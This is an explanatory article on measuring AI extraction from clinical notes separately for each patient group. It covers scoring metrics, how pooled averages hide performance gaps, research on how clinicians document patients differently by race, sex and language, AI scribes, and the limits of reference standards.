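# Measuring AI extraction from medical records separately for each patient group

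## What AI extraction from clinical notes does and how its errors are counted

Clinical information extraction uses software to turn the free text in medical records into structured data that a computer can sort, count and search in a table. This free text, called clinical notes, includes discharge summaries, clinic notes and radiology reports. Hospitals and researchers want structured data from the notes because much of the information isn't available elsewhere in usable form. Hospitals assign diagnosis codes for billing, but those codes vary between institutions, leave out secondary conditions and often lag behind treatment, as Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues explain in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (2026). Codes for social circumstances such as housing and work are even less complete. *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, a systematic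 review of 142 studies on finding such circumstances in text, cites one study in which text extraction captured them in 80% of cases, compared with 38% for the structured fields alone.

Developers usually publish one score for all patients. Stratified evaluation means computing that score separately for each patient group, for instance by sex, race and ethnicity, age or language. A performance gap is the difference in a given score between two groups. Clinicians write about some groups differently, which is enough reason to check for performance gaps.

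### From note to table

Here is an invented note:

> 74-year-old woman with worsening breathlessness. Heart failure, atrial fibrillation. No diabetes. Started furosemide 40 mg daily. Lives alone. She should call the clinic if her ankles swell again.

Say a hospital wants four kinds of fact from notes like this: diagnoses, drug decisions, living situation and advice to the patient. An extraction system takes in the text and returns a list of spans, each with a category. A span is the exact stretch of text that states a fact, so "Heart failure" would be labelled as a diagnosis and "Lives alone" as a living situation. Some systems instead answer fixed questions about the whole note. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues asked 46 language models whether each of 29 conditions was present in each of 380 notes.

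The oldest systems run on rules. A programmer supplies a dictionary of terms and some patterns, such as a drug name followed by a number and "mg", and the software marks any text that matches. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, describe rules as easy to interpret and good in narrow settings with rigid templates, but weak on negation, uncertainty and the writing habits of other hospitals. A carelessly written rule would record this patient as having diabetes because the word "diabetes" appears in her note.

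A trained span tagger learns from notes in which people have marked the right answers. Most current taggers build on BERT or a related model, which are fairly small language models that can label each word in its context, and they need a new set of marked notes for each new task. With a prompted large language model, the user needs no marked notes and instead writes an instruction, often with a required output format, from which the model generates the entries. All three approaches remain in use. Only about a fifth of the 142 studies on social circumstances used large language models, and as late as May 2026, Wang, Kabir and colleagues were still developing rules alongside language models for the same task in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*.

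Researchers use the resulting tables to choose patients for studies by their extracted diagnoses. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested models on notes about scarring and inflammatory lung diseases, with the goal of building a patient registry. Hospitals use extracted data to measure the quality of care and to watch for medication errors. Extracted decisions can also feed alerts to clinicians and summaries for patients, the two uses Elgaar and Amiri (2026) have in mind in *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*. Missing "Lives alone" in a note matters more in a program that arranges home visits than in a study of heart drugs.

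### Scoring the invented note

A system is scored against a reference standard, which is a set of right answers written by people. For Mukherjee and colleagues, a medical student and a first-year radiology resident wrote the answers under a senior radiologist. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a manual chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary.

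Suppose the human annotator marks five spans in the invented note and the system returns four:

| Reference standard | System's output | Exact matching | Overlap matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Heart failure | true positive | true positive |
| atrial fibrillation | atrial fibrillation | true positive | true positive |
| Started furosemide 40 mg daily | furosemide 40 mg | false negative and false positive | true positive |
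| Lives alone | (nothing) | false negative | false negative |
| should call the clinic if her ankles swell again | (nothing) | false negative | false negative |
| (nothing) | diabetes | false positive | false positive |

A true positive is a fact that the system found and the reference standard contains. A false negative is a fact in the reference standard that the system missed, and a false positive is an entry that the reference standard does not support. Three scores follow:

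- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives). Medical papers often call it sensitivity, and one minus recall is the false-negative rate.
- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), also known as positive predictive value.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would.

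Under exact matching, where the system's span must equal the annotator's, the invented note yields two true positives, three false negatives and two false positives. Recall is 2/5, or 40%, precision is 2/4, or 50%, and F1 is 44%. The furosemide entry counts as both a false negative and a false positive. Overlap matching accepts a span that shares enough words with the annotator's. Elgaar and Amiri require the shared words to make up at least half of all the words in either span, and the category to agree. "Furosemide 40 mg" shares three words out of five with the annotator's span, so it passes at 0.6. Counting it as correct raises recall to 60%, precision to 75% and F1 to 67% without any change to the system.

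The matching rule changes the score just as much on real notes. Elgaar and Amiri trained a tagger to find medical decisions in hospital discharge summaries and scored it on 6,851 spans. Recall was 48% with exact matching and 71% with overlap matching. They conclude that many of the apparent misses were disagreements about where a span begins and ends. Exact matching counts harmless differences as errors, while overlap matching can accept a span that is missing a word like "daily", which a pharmacist would want. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

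The list omits plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, because it is impractical for span systems and can mislead for yes-or-no questions. A note contains countless stretches of text that state no relevant fact, so there is no sensible way to count the ones a span system was right to leave alone. Accuracy can be calculated for yes-or-no questions, but it can make a poor system look good. In the data of Mukherjee and colleagues, about 15% of the pairs of note and condition were positive, so a system that always answered "no" would be about 85% accurate and find nothing. The smallest Qwen 1.5 model they tested had a recall of 100% and a precision of 15.1%, which is what answering "yes" to everything would produce. Its F1 was 26.3%. Martin and colleagues saw a milder case of the same problem in Llama 3.2 3B, which had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a positive predictive value of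 0.4.

F1 reveals such extremes but obscures differences between systems that perform reasonably well. In the same benchmark, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same F1 score, at 70.3% and 71.2%, but GPT-4 missed 39% of the conditions present and Llama missed 21.5%. GPT-4 had fewer false positives, which offset its additional misses. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well score higher, but F1 will still combine both kinds of error into one number. Two patient groups could likewise have equal F1 scores and quite different rates of missed facts.

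Performance also depends on the kind of system, in some settings by a wide margin. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compared two trained BERT taggers with language models on Japanese clinical text. Under a lenient matching rule, the taggers scored an F1 of about 0.84, while the best language model given only a prompt scored 0.337. After further training on marked examples, most of the language models outscored the taggers, with F1 scores of 0.882 to 0.914. A performance gap measured on a prompted model may therefore not carry over to a trained version of the same model, let alone to a rule-based system.

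### How an average hides a gap

Take a test set with 1,000 facts in its reference standard, 800 about patients in group A and 200 about patients in group B. The system finds 90% of group A's facts and 60% of group B's. Overall recall is

(720 + 120) / 1,000 = 84%.

A developer could publish the overall recall of 84% in good faith. But a system with 84% recall in both groups would get the same figure, so it hides the 30-point gap between the groups. The system missed 80 facts in each group, so half of all the misses were in the group with a fifth of the facts.

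The problem gets worse when group B is smaller. With 950 facts from A and 50 from B, at the same two rates, overall recall rises to 88.5%. Each group's weight is its share of the facts, which may differ from its share of the patients, so each patient in a group with shorter notes counts for less.

Mukherjee and colleagues report results by model, note length and medical condition, but not by patient group. Scores varied widely by condition, with the Llama family averaging an F1 of 76.7% on hypertension and 11.6% on drug abuse. Splitting the results by patient group would use the same calculation, but it requires knowing which group each note's patient belongs to.

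### Two senses of "language"

"Language" can mean the language the patient speaks or the language of the note, and the two often differ. Clinicians at American hospitals usually write notes in English, even for patients with limited English proficiency, meaning those who do not speak English well enough to receive care without language help. Elgaar and Amiri compare text about English-speaking and non-English-speaking patients, and all of that text is in English.

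Comparing extraction across the languages notes are written in is different from comparing it across patient groups. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested 15 models on six clinical tasks and found largely consistent performance on English, Dutch and Czech reports. That is encouraging for hospitals in Prague, but it does not show whether a Chicago hospital's system misses more about Czech-speaking patients. The question of note language also remains open. Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), working with Dutch records in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, still name the lack of development and validation outside English as an obstacle.

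### Where a gap can enter

The path from a patient to the use of their data has five stages: the note, the reference standard, the system, the score and the use itself. A gap can arise at any stage, which we can illustrate by following one fact from the invented note, that the woman lives alone.

A patient who lives alone may speak little English, and on a busy ward with no interpreter nobody asks about her home, so the note never records that she lives alone. If this happens more often to patients like her, it is a documentation difference, a systematic difference in what clinicians write about patients of different groups, or how they write it. If the note does record the fact, the annotator may still overlook it, and a system that correctly finds it will be scored as having made a false positive. The system may also miss the fact because the clinician phrased it unusually, and an average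 pooled across groups can hide that error. If the system doesn't extract the fact, a program that uses its output to send nurses to people who live alone will not send one to her.

Recall measures only part of what is missing from an extracted table. Its denominator is the number of facts in the reference standard, so a fact that no clinician wrote down cannot count as a miss. A system could therefore have identical recall in every group and still produce a much less complete table for some patients than for others.

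It is well established in medical AI that bias can occur at any stage from data collection to implementation, and *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines AI bias in these terms. Tests for such bias in clinical text have been much rarer.

### How rarely anyone has checked

*Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic count of fairness assessments in this field. Its search, run between 18 and 25 October 2023, covered six databases and three search engines and found 355 papers. Of these, 24 applied language processing to patient data for a clinical task and assessed the fairness of the result. Not all 24 were about extraction, since a clinical task could also be predicting an outcome from a note, so fewer than 24 may have checked the fairness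 of extraction systems.

The evidence was narrow in other ways. Every hospital in the 24 studies was in the United States. Most of the studies examined gender and race or ethnicity, and fewer examined age. Anadria and colleagues suspect that the available records often identified only these groups. Most of the public text came from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and from datasets derived from it. Whether a study finds a gap between patient groups in MIMIC may therefore depend on how the staff of one teaching hospital write and whom they treat.

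Later reviews cover more studies but find much the same. Liu and colleagues searched up to September 2024 and included 467 papers on fairness in all types of clinical AI. Half used static tables of patient data, 31% used images, and text was among the less common types. Six papers used MIMIC, the only public text collection that appeared in five or more. The review of 142 studies on social circumstances runs to November 2025 and is more relevant here because it covers only extraction and classification of text. It concludes that few studies systematically examined algorithmic bias, and by its own checklist nearly half did not report the demographics of the people in their data. It recommends testing systems at hospitals that supplied no training data and reporting results by population subgroup. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* sets out the protocol for a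 broader systematic review.

Guidance for people who build these systems has been slow to include measurement by patient group. Chen, He and colleagues propose an evaluation framework that includes F1, formatting errors, reviewers' time and computing cost. They write that fairness across patient subgroups "should also be examined" but give no metric for it.

Some recent benchmarks do report results by patient group. *EarlyDx* (2026), in which models propose diagnoses for emergency patients, reports F1 scores that are roughly flat across race, sex and language but decline steadily with age. However, a model can read a note correctly and still propose the wrong diagnosis, so these scores don't isolate extraction errors. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital notes, also reports accuracy by demographic group, but its authors call the comparisons severely underpowered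 because each group has at most 26 patients.

Researchers sometimes cannot compare patient groups because they lack access to the necessary data. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, a study of hospital notes about older adults, lists the groups that future evaluations should compare, including people who need an interpreter and people who live in care homes. The researchers could not compare any of these groups because the organizations that controlled the data would not let them link the notes to patient identifiers.

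## How notes about different patient groups differ

Researchers have compared how much clinicians write about patients in different groups, which facts they record, what style they write in and what attitude they show to the patient. Most of the differences they found are modest, and in some comparisons they found none. The causes are usually uncertain.

### How much clinicians write

The crudest way to compare notes is by length. Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes*, counted the words in 12,905 outpatient notes about 1,562 patients in the southern United States. The notes were typically more than 800 words long. After adjustment for age, notes about Black patients were 21 words longer than notes about White patients, and notes about Hispanic patients were 16 words longer. Neither difference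 was statistically significant, and the data make a large difference unlikely. For Black patients, the 95% confidence interval ran from 17 words shorter to 58 words longer.

But templates and pasted text can make a note long without adding facts. Counting the facts takes expert readers, and the *MedDec* dataset (Elgaar, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) makes such a count possible. It contains 451 discharge summaries of intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, one version of the Boston hospital records. Two experts independently marked every span that stated a medical decision, and a third settled their disagreements. Elgaar and Amiri later trained and tested their tagger on MedDec.

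MedDec defines "decision" broadly. Its ten categories come from DICTUM, a taxonomy of medical decisions, and the most common, "defining problem", covers diagnoses and other judgments about what is wrong with the patient. In the invented note, "Heart failure" would be a defining-problem decision, "Started furosemide 40 mg daily" a drug decision and the instruction to call the clinic an advice decision. "Lives alone" would not count as a decision. The first two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.93 for drugs but only 0.12 for treatment goals, so comparisons of the rarer categories are less reliable.

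Amiri, Vakil and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Race, Sex, and Language Proficiency Disparities in Documented Medical Decisions*, used the 56,759 decisions in MedDec to compare patients by race, sex and English proficiency. Groups of patients can also differ in how ill they are and where they receive care. The researchers therefore made their comparisons within subgroups that shared a diagnosis group, a type of intensive-care unit, a resuscitation status and a similar burden of other illnesses. They tested each difference in the number of decisions with Welch's t-test:

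t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s² is the variance within a group and n is its number of patients. A value of t far from zero is hard to explain by chance, and Welch's version doesn't require the two groups to have the same size or variance. Running many tests will produce a few significant results by chance, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, for example, each result would need a p-value below 0.0005.

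Three differences passed, all of them in defining-problem decisions and all between patients with and without English proficiency:

| Diagnosis group | English-proficient: patients | Decisions (per patient) | Not English-proficient: patients | Decisions (per patient) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory diseases | 26 | 1,812 (70) | 22 | 1,036 (47) | 5.07 |
| Endocrine, nutritional, metabolic and immunity disorders | 22 | 1,550 (70) | 22 | 1,100 (50) | 4.43 |
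| Other metabolic and immunity disorders | 19 | 1,347 (71) | 13 | 571 (44) | 4.49 |

The totals for circulatory disease, 1,812 against 1,036, exaggerate the gap because the groups differ in size. Per patient, the summaries of those without English proficiency still contained about a third fewer of these decisions. Many of the same people probably appear in all three rows, because the diagnosis codes in the third row are a subset of those in the second, and patients with heart disease often have a metabolic disorder too. The rows therefore don't confirm the difference independently. Every patient in the table was in a coronary care unit, had full resuscitation status and fell in the lowest third for other illnesses.

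Across all of MedDec, the gap nearly disappears, with an average of 55.1 defining-problem decisions for the 260 English-proficient patients and 54.8 for the 45 patients without English proficiency. Outside the circulatory subgroup, the gap reverses, to 54 decisions per English-proficient patient and 62 per patient without English proficiency. Those patients are not matched on illness or ward, which may explain the reversal. Even so, the finding from the coronary care unit can't be generalized to all discharge summaries.

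Amiri and colleagues found no significant difference by sex or race. The result for sex is somewhat reliable, since men averaged 50 defining-problem decisions and women 49, and both groups were fairly large. The result for race is less reliable. Black and White patients had almost the same average, but there were only 42 Black, 23 Hispanic and 12 Asian patients, and the researchers acknowledge that the small sample could have hidden differences. The paper's list of key points refers to disparities associated with sex, which its results do not support. Elgaar and Amiri repeated the error in 2026 by citing the earlier paper as evidence of a smaller difference by sex.

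### Which facts they record

Notes about two patient groups can contain the same number of facts but different kinds. In MedDec, the mix of decisions is similar for men and women, with every category's share within one percentage point. The clearest difference by language is in advice to the patient. The summaries contain 5.6 pieces of advice per English-proficient patient and 4.2 per patient without English proficiency, a quarter fewer. This gap was not among the significant results, so it is worth testing in a larger dataset.

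Larger differences appear in notes about children's sleep. Davenport, Sirrianni and Chisolm (2024), in *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, searched primary-care notes about 44,244 patients aged 5 to 18 in Ohio for 178 sleep-related terms. They grouped the terms by topic and compared patient groups using odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. After they adjusted for age, sex, type of clinician and whether the note came before or during the pandemic, the odds ratios for terms about satisfaction with sleep were 0.59 for Black patients, 0.52 for Hispanic patients and 0.49 for Asian patients, each compared with White patients. If 40% of White patients had such a term in their notes, an odds ratio of 0.59 would mean that about 28% of Black patients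 did.

Black patients' notes were more likely to mention daytime sleepiness (odds ratio 1.16), so clinicians did not simply write less about sleep for them. The terms most characteristic of White patients' notes tended to name specific sleep problems that could lead to a referral. Notes for other groups more often used broad descriptions or mentioned daytime consequences such as napping and irritability. An extraction system that searches for named sleep disorders could therefore overlook patients whose notes describe only the consequences. Davenport and colleagues had no separate measure of how the children slept, so they could not tell whether clinicians had missed problems or the children had different ones.

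### Writing style

Notes can state the same fact in a clipped phrase or a full sentence. "Started furosemide 40 mg daily" contains many specific terms, while "She should call the clinic if her ankles swell again" consists mostly of common words. Elgaar and Amiri's tagger missed more of the spans written in the second style, so differences in style between patient groups' notes can contribute to a performance gap.

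In an appendix, Elgaar and Amiri compared the style of MedDec spans across patient groups. They measured the shares of proper nouns, pronouns and common words, the number of syllables per word, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a readability score based on word and sentence length. They also checked each span for negations and hedges such as "possibly" and "likely". They then standardized each measure by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and averaged the results within each group.

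Spans about patients recorded as non-English-speaking had fewer proper nouns, fewer syllables per word and a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade. Proper nouns in these notes are often drug names or conditions named after people, so the text about these patients was simpler and less specific. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that clinicians may have adapted their language to the patient or recorded less detail. The comparison is less clear because the non-English-speaking group probably includes patients with no recorded language. MedDec's 45 patients without English proficiency supplied only about a third as many spans as the group contains.

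Spans about women had more pronouns, slightly more hedges and fewer proper nouns than spans about men. A different mix of decisions is unlikely to explain this, since advice, the most conversational category, makes up nearly the same share of decisions for women (3.5%) and men (3.4%). Differences between the major ethnic groups were weak. A few small groups had extreme values, which Elgaar and Amiri attribute to the small number of spans. In the text, they give the direction of all these differences but not the size, so even the clearer ones may be slight.

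### Attitude to the patient

Most research on attitude in medical notes concerns stigmatizing language, words that blame or label patients or cast doubt on what they say. Such language can affect extraction as well as respect for patients, because a system has to determine whether "claims to take her tablets" means the patient takes them.

*Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine studies published up to April 2022. Sun and colleagues found the largest difference. They searched 40,113 notes at an Illinois medical center for 15 negative descriptors, such as "refused", "agitated" and "not compliant". After adjustment, the odds of at least one appearing were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. In outpatient notes, Beach and colleagues found up to 50% higher odds of language expressing doubt or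 judgment about the patient. The studies defined stigmatizing language differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

A later, larger study found a much smaller difference. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025) ran a trained language model over 206,248 notes about 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals in the northeastern United States. The model flagged stigmatizing language in the notes of 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of White patients, an odds ratio of 1.39. Adjusting for age, marital status, insurance and preferred language reduced the ratio to 1.22, and further adjusting for details of the birth reduced it to 1.16 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.31). For Hispanic patients, a small initial difference disappeared after the first adjustment.

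Black patients were also more likely to have positive language in their notes, at 64.9% compared with 58.6% for White patients. One possible reason that both positive and stigmatizing language were more common for Black patients is that their records contained more text. Hulchafo and colleagues counted a patient in a category if any of her notes contained that kind of language, so each extra note made her more likely to be counted. They partly addressed this by analyzing shorter and longer stays separately, and the difference in stigmatizing language was similar in both.

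The comparison is less certain because the hospitals had no recorded race or ethnicity for 45% of the patients, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. The language model that flagged the sentences is also a kind of extraction system, and its F1 ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the category. If it made more mistakes on notes about one group, those mistakes would distort the comparison.

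Differences in tone are also small. In the diabetes notes, Bilotta and colleagues used software that scores text against lists of emotional words. Notes about Black patients scored about 17% higher than notes about White patients on negative adjectives, and about 4% higher on words for fear and disgust. Notes about Hispanic patients had fewer positive adjectives, trust verbs and words for joy, but of these, only the difference in joy words remained statistically significant using a stricter 99% confidence interval. The list for fear and disgust includes "abnormal", "adverse" and "distress", which are ordinary words in medical notes. The analysis also adjusted for age but not for how ill the patients were, so differences in illness may explain some of the difference in tone.

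### Race without the words for race

A model can combine many small differences into a strong signal. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested this on nursing notes about 28,032 patients in MIMIC and 29,807 at Columbia University Medical Center in New York, all of whom had reported their race as Black or White. They deleted explicit terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" and trained models to predict race from the remaining text. The best model had an AUC of 0.83 on MIMIC and 0.78 at Columbia. AUC here is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for being Black than a randomly chosen White patient, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Davenport and colleagues predicted race and ethnicity from sleep-related terms alone, with an average AUC of 0.72.

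Some of the words that indicate a patient's race reflect illness or culture. "Sickle", "asthma" and "hypertension" indicated that a patient was Black, while "Russian" and "kosher" indicated that a patient was White. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" were also strong signs that a patient was White, although nurses should record those symptoms in everyone. Adam and colleagues raise the possibility that nurses overlook skin damage on darker skin, but say their analysis cannot establish this.

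Notes also differed in how they described family and temperament. Among married women in MIMIC, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, while "family members" was more common for Black patients. "Difficult" appeared for 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients. Part of that gap comes from "difficult stick", which describes veins that are hard to reach with a needle, not the patient's temperament. At Columbia, "demanding" was rare overall but more than twice as common for Black patients (1.2% against 0.5%).

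After the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the MIMIC notes, the AUC was still 0.73, so no short list of words accounts for the result.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from redacted notes, and the physicians were right 54% of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. They conclude that models can detect race where human experts cannot, but the physicians' score is not a fair comparison with the model's AUC of 0.83, because the model would have done little better than chance on the same ten notes. The score does suggest that a person reviewing notes one at a time would struggle to notice which wording reveals race.

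Deleting race from the text doesn't stop a model from using it. In a simulation with real notes and an invented treatment, researchers made doctors' decisions favor White patients by 30 percentage points. A model trained on those decisions and the redacted notes recommended the treatment to Black patients nearly 10 points less often.

### What could explain the differences

Counting words or decisions can show that notes differ, but not why. Bilotta and colleagues acknowledge that in their own results, phrases such as "uncontrolled" may appear because billing or legal rules require them, and may not reflect the clinician's attitude. There are at least five possible explanations for such differences, and more than one can be true of the same set of notes.

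Illness is the most obvious reason that notes differ between groups. A patient with more conditions needs more diagnoses written down, and conditions such as sickle cell disease are more common in some groups. In the birth notes, the odds ratio for stigmatizing language fell from 1.39 to 1.16 after adjustment for other patient characteristics, which shows how much these can contribute to a raw difference. Amiri and colleagues matched patients on diagnosis and burden of illness, so the gap in the coronary care unit is harder to explain by illness. However, their matching was broad, and they did not account for education or income.

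Staff on different wards write notes differently, and patient groups may be unevenly spread among the wards. This can't fully explain the traces of race in nursing notes, because Adam and colleagues' best model for predicting race from the notes had an AUC above 0.7 in every type of unit they tested.

The wording of a note depends heavily on who wrote it. In the diabetes notes, differences between physicians accounted for 41% of the variation in negative adjectives, and differences between patients accounted for 7%. If Black patients happened to see physicians who write bluntly about everyone, their notes would look more negative even if no physician treated them differently. Bilotta and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical model, and Davenport and colleagues adjusted for the type of clinician, but a simple comparison of group averages makes neither adjustment.

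For patients with limited English proficiency, the use of an interpreter may determine what the note contains. Clinicians may ask fewer questions when they have no interpreter, and when they have one, they depend on what the interpreter passes on. Amiri and colleagues did not match on interpreter use, so they could not separate its effect from that of the patient's language.

Most of this research investigates whether clinician bias explains the differences. The findings on skin symptoms and on words like "demanding" are consistent with bias, but a difference that remains after adjustment could also come from unmeasured factors. Bilotta and colleagues propose experiments in which actors play the patients, so that the patient's apparent identity changes while the illness and the conversation stay the same. No analysis of existing notes can hold both constant in this way.

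### AI scribes

AI scribes draft a growing number of notes from recorded and transcribed conversations between clinicians and patients. If the software processes some patients' speech less accurately, notes could differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the clinician. Published evidence covers individual steps in this process but does not establish whether the finished notes are less complete for some groups.

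Speech recognition errors are one way notes can differ between patient groups. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, compared automatic transcripts of Black and White patients talking with home-care nurses. With one Amazon transcription service, the median word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026). These were general-purpose transcripts rather than finished notes, and a scribe's language model might correct some errors from context or omit a garbled passage.

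Interpreted conversations are another source of differences. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors, recorded medical students acting them out, and played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Errors in interpreting the patient's words got through far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). In one scene, the interpreter left out the patient's mention of hearing poorly, and one scribe wrote that the patient had no other hearing problems.

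The study did not compare the scribes' notes with notes that clinicians wrote themselves. A clinician who speaks no Spanish would have heard only the interpreter's version and would probably have recorded the same errors. In two scenes, one of the scribes included a symptom that the patient had mentioned in Spanish but the interpreter had omitted. A scribe could therefore narrow the gap for these patients in some conversations and widen it in others. The scribes processed the recordings in August 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

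Scribes also change which facts reach the record. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch general practitioners before and after they began using a scribe. The notes became longer, with 18% more elements of the treatment plan but 20% fewer symptoms. The doctors reported poorer summaries when patients switched between languages or when several people took part in the conversation, both of which may be more common for some groups than for others. In interviews about patients' experience of the tool, the researchers saw no differences by age, ethnic background or education, but they left out some patients because of a language barrier. They did not compare the completeness of the notes between groups.

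*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of scribe drafts with the final versions signed by clinicians at a California health system. Terms from a list of 251 stigmatizing expressions appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions, so editing added more such terms than it removed. The list is imprecise, because "control" alone made up more than a third of the matches in the drafts and "failure" was also among the most common matches, although both have routine uses in phrases such as "blood pressure control" and "heart failure". Terms that clinicians often added, such as "apparently" and "poor historian", are better evidence of doubt about the patient.

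Zhou and colleagues did not break their results down by patient group, so we can't tell from them whether scribes or their editors treat some patients more harshly. Few evaluations of scribes have been designed to answer such questions. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) reports that most have examined mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations.

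## Facts the notes leave out and errors in the reference standard

Recall does not account for facts that clinicians never wrote down, because annotators build the reference standard from the same notes that the system reads. If clinicians document one group less fully, the extracted data can therefore miss more facts about that group even when recall is equal across groups.

### Documented share and extracted share

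Suppose we knew every true fact about a group of patients. The share of those facts that reaches the extracted table is the product of two rates:

share captured = share documented × share of documented facts extracted

The second rate is recall as developers usually report it. Say clinicians document 80% of the facts about group A and 60% of the facts about group B, and the system extracts 90% of the documented facts in both groups:

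- Group A: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72
- Group B: 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

The share of facts captured in the table is 18 percentage points lower for group B than for group A, although a stratified evaluation would find no difference in extraction performance. Perfect extraction in both groups would widen the gap to 20 points, with 80% of the facts captured for group A and 60% for group B.

Documented shares can differ this much in practice. In *Lost in translation*, a study of 1,410 child emergencies in Germany, emergency crews recorded the events leading up to the emergency for 94.1% of German-speaking patients and 68.9% of foreign-language patients. Every emergency has events leading up to it, so these figures should be close to the true documented shares, and a system with 90% recall would capture about 85% and 62%. The study included only 45 foreign-language patients, but the difference remained after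 adjustment for age, sex and level of consciousness. Documentation of current medication did not differ between the groups, so a gap in one kind of fact doesn't imply a gap in another.

To measure the share of facts that notes document, researchers need a source other than the note, such as a recording of the visit. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with the resulting notes. Only 31 notes accurately reflected the issues the patient had raised. Eight of the patients were African American, too few for a comparison by race. Recordings also can't capture what a patient never mentioned.

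Another option is to ask patients directly. In *Making Symptoms Visible*, children with cancer rated their own symptoms. Severe pain appeared in the medical records for 62.5% of the reports children made in hospital and 22% of those they made at home. Patients who spend less time with clinicians may have less complete notes for that reason alone.

### Checking a system against patients' own answers

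Social circumstances are hard to extract from medical records because clinicians often don't ask about them. In *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared extracted circumstances with patients' own reports. At the University of Florida's health system, 1,001 adults completed a confidential survey for $25. The comparison covers only the 414 who also had usable clinical notes and had answered a similar questionnaire in the hospital's record system.

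The extraction system, SODA, uses a trained language model that had scored an F1 above 0.90 against expert annotations. It read a year of each patient's notes and flagged a circumstance if any note mentioned it. Sensitivity here is the share of patients reporting a circumstance in the survey whom SODA flagged for it, so it depends on both whether the notes mention the circumstance and whether SODA detects it. The last column gives the share of the same patients who also reported the circumstance in the hospital's questionnaire.

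| Circumstance | Patients reporting it in the survey | Patients flagged by the system | System's sensitivity | System's precision | Also reported to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial constraints | 177 | 58 | 16.4% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Limited education | 87 | 34 | 10.3% | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| Low physical activity | 76 | 14 | 5.3% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Low social connection | 63 | 16 | 6.3% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
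| Alcohol use | 60 | 199 | 55.0% | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| Lack of transportation | 53 | 0 | 0% | none flagged | 5.7% |
| Unstable housing | 22 | 0 | 0% | none flagged | 13.6% |
| Abuse | 18 | 49 | 5.6% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Drug use | 15 | 44 | 0% | 0% | not asked |

Sensitivity was between 0% and 16.4% for everything except alcohol. Sensitivity for alcohol was 55%, but the system flagged nearly half of all patients, including 47% of those who did not report alcohol use.

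Missing documentation probably explains many of the misses, but we can't tell from the study how many. Wang and colleagues examined 60 misses, ten from each of six domains, and found only 4 where the system had clearly overlooked something in the note. In another 21, the patient had given the clinic a different answer, the record and the survey measured different things, or the available note was too short to judge. That leaves 35 cases with absent or indirect documentation, though the paper describes these as "a smaller number". The reviewers also relied on AI-assisted sorting and keyword searches, and 20 of the 60 linked notes were stubs such as phone messages.

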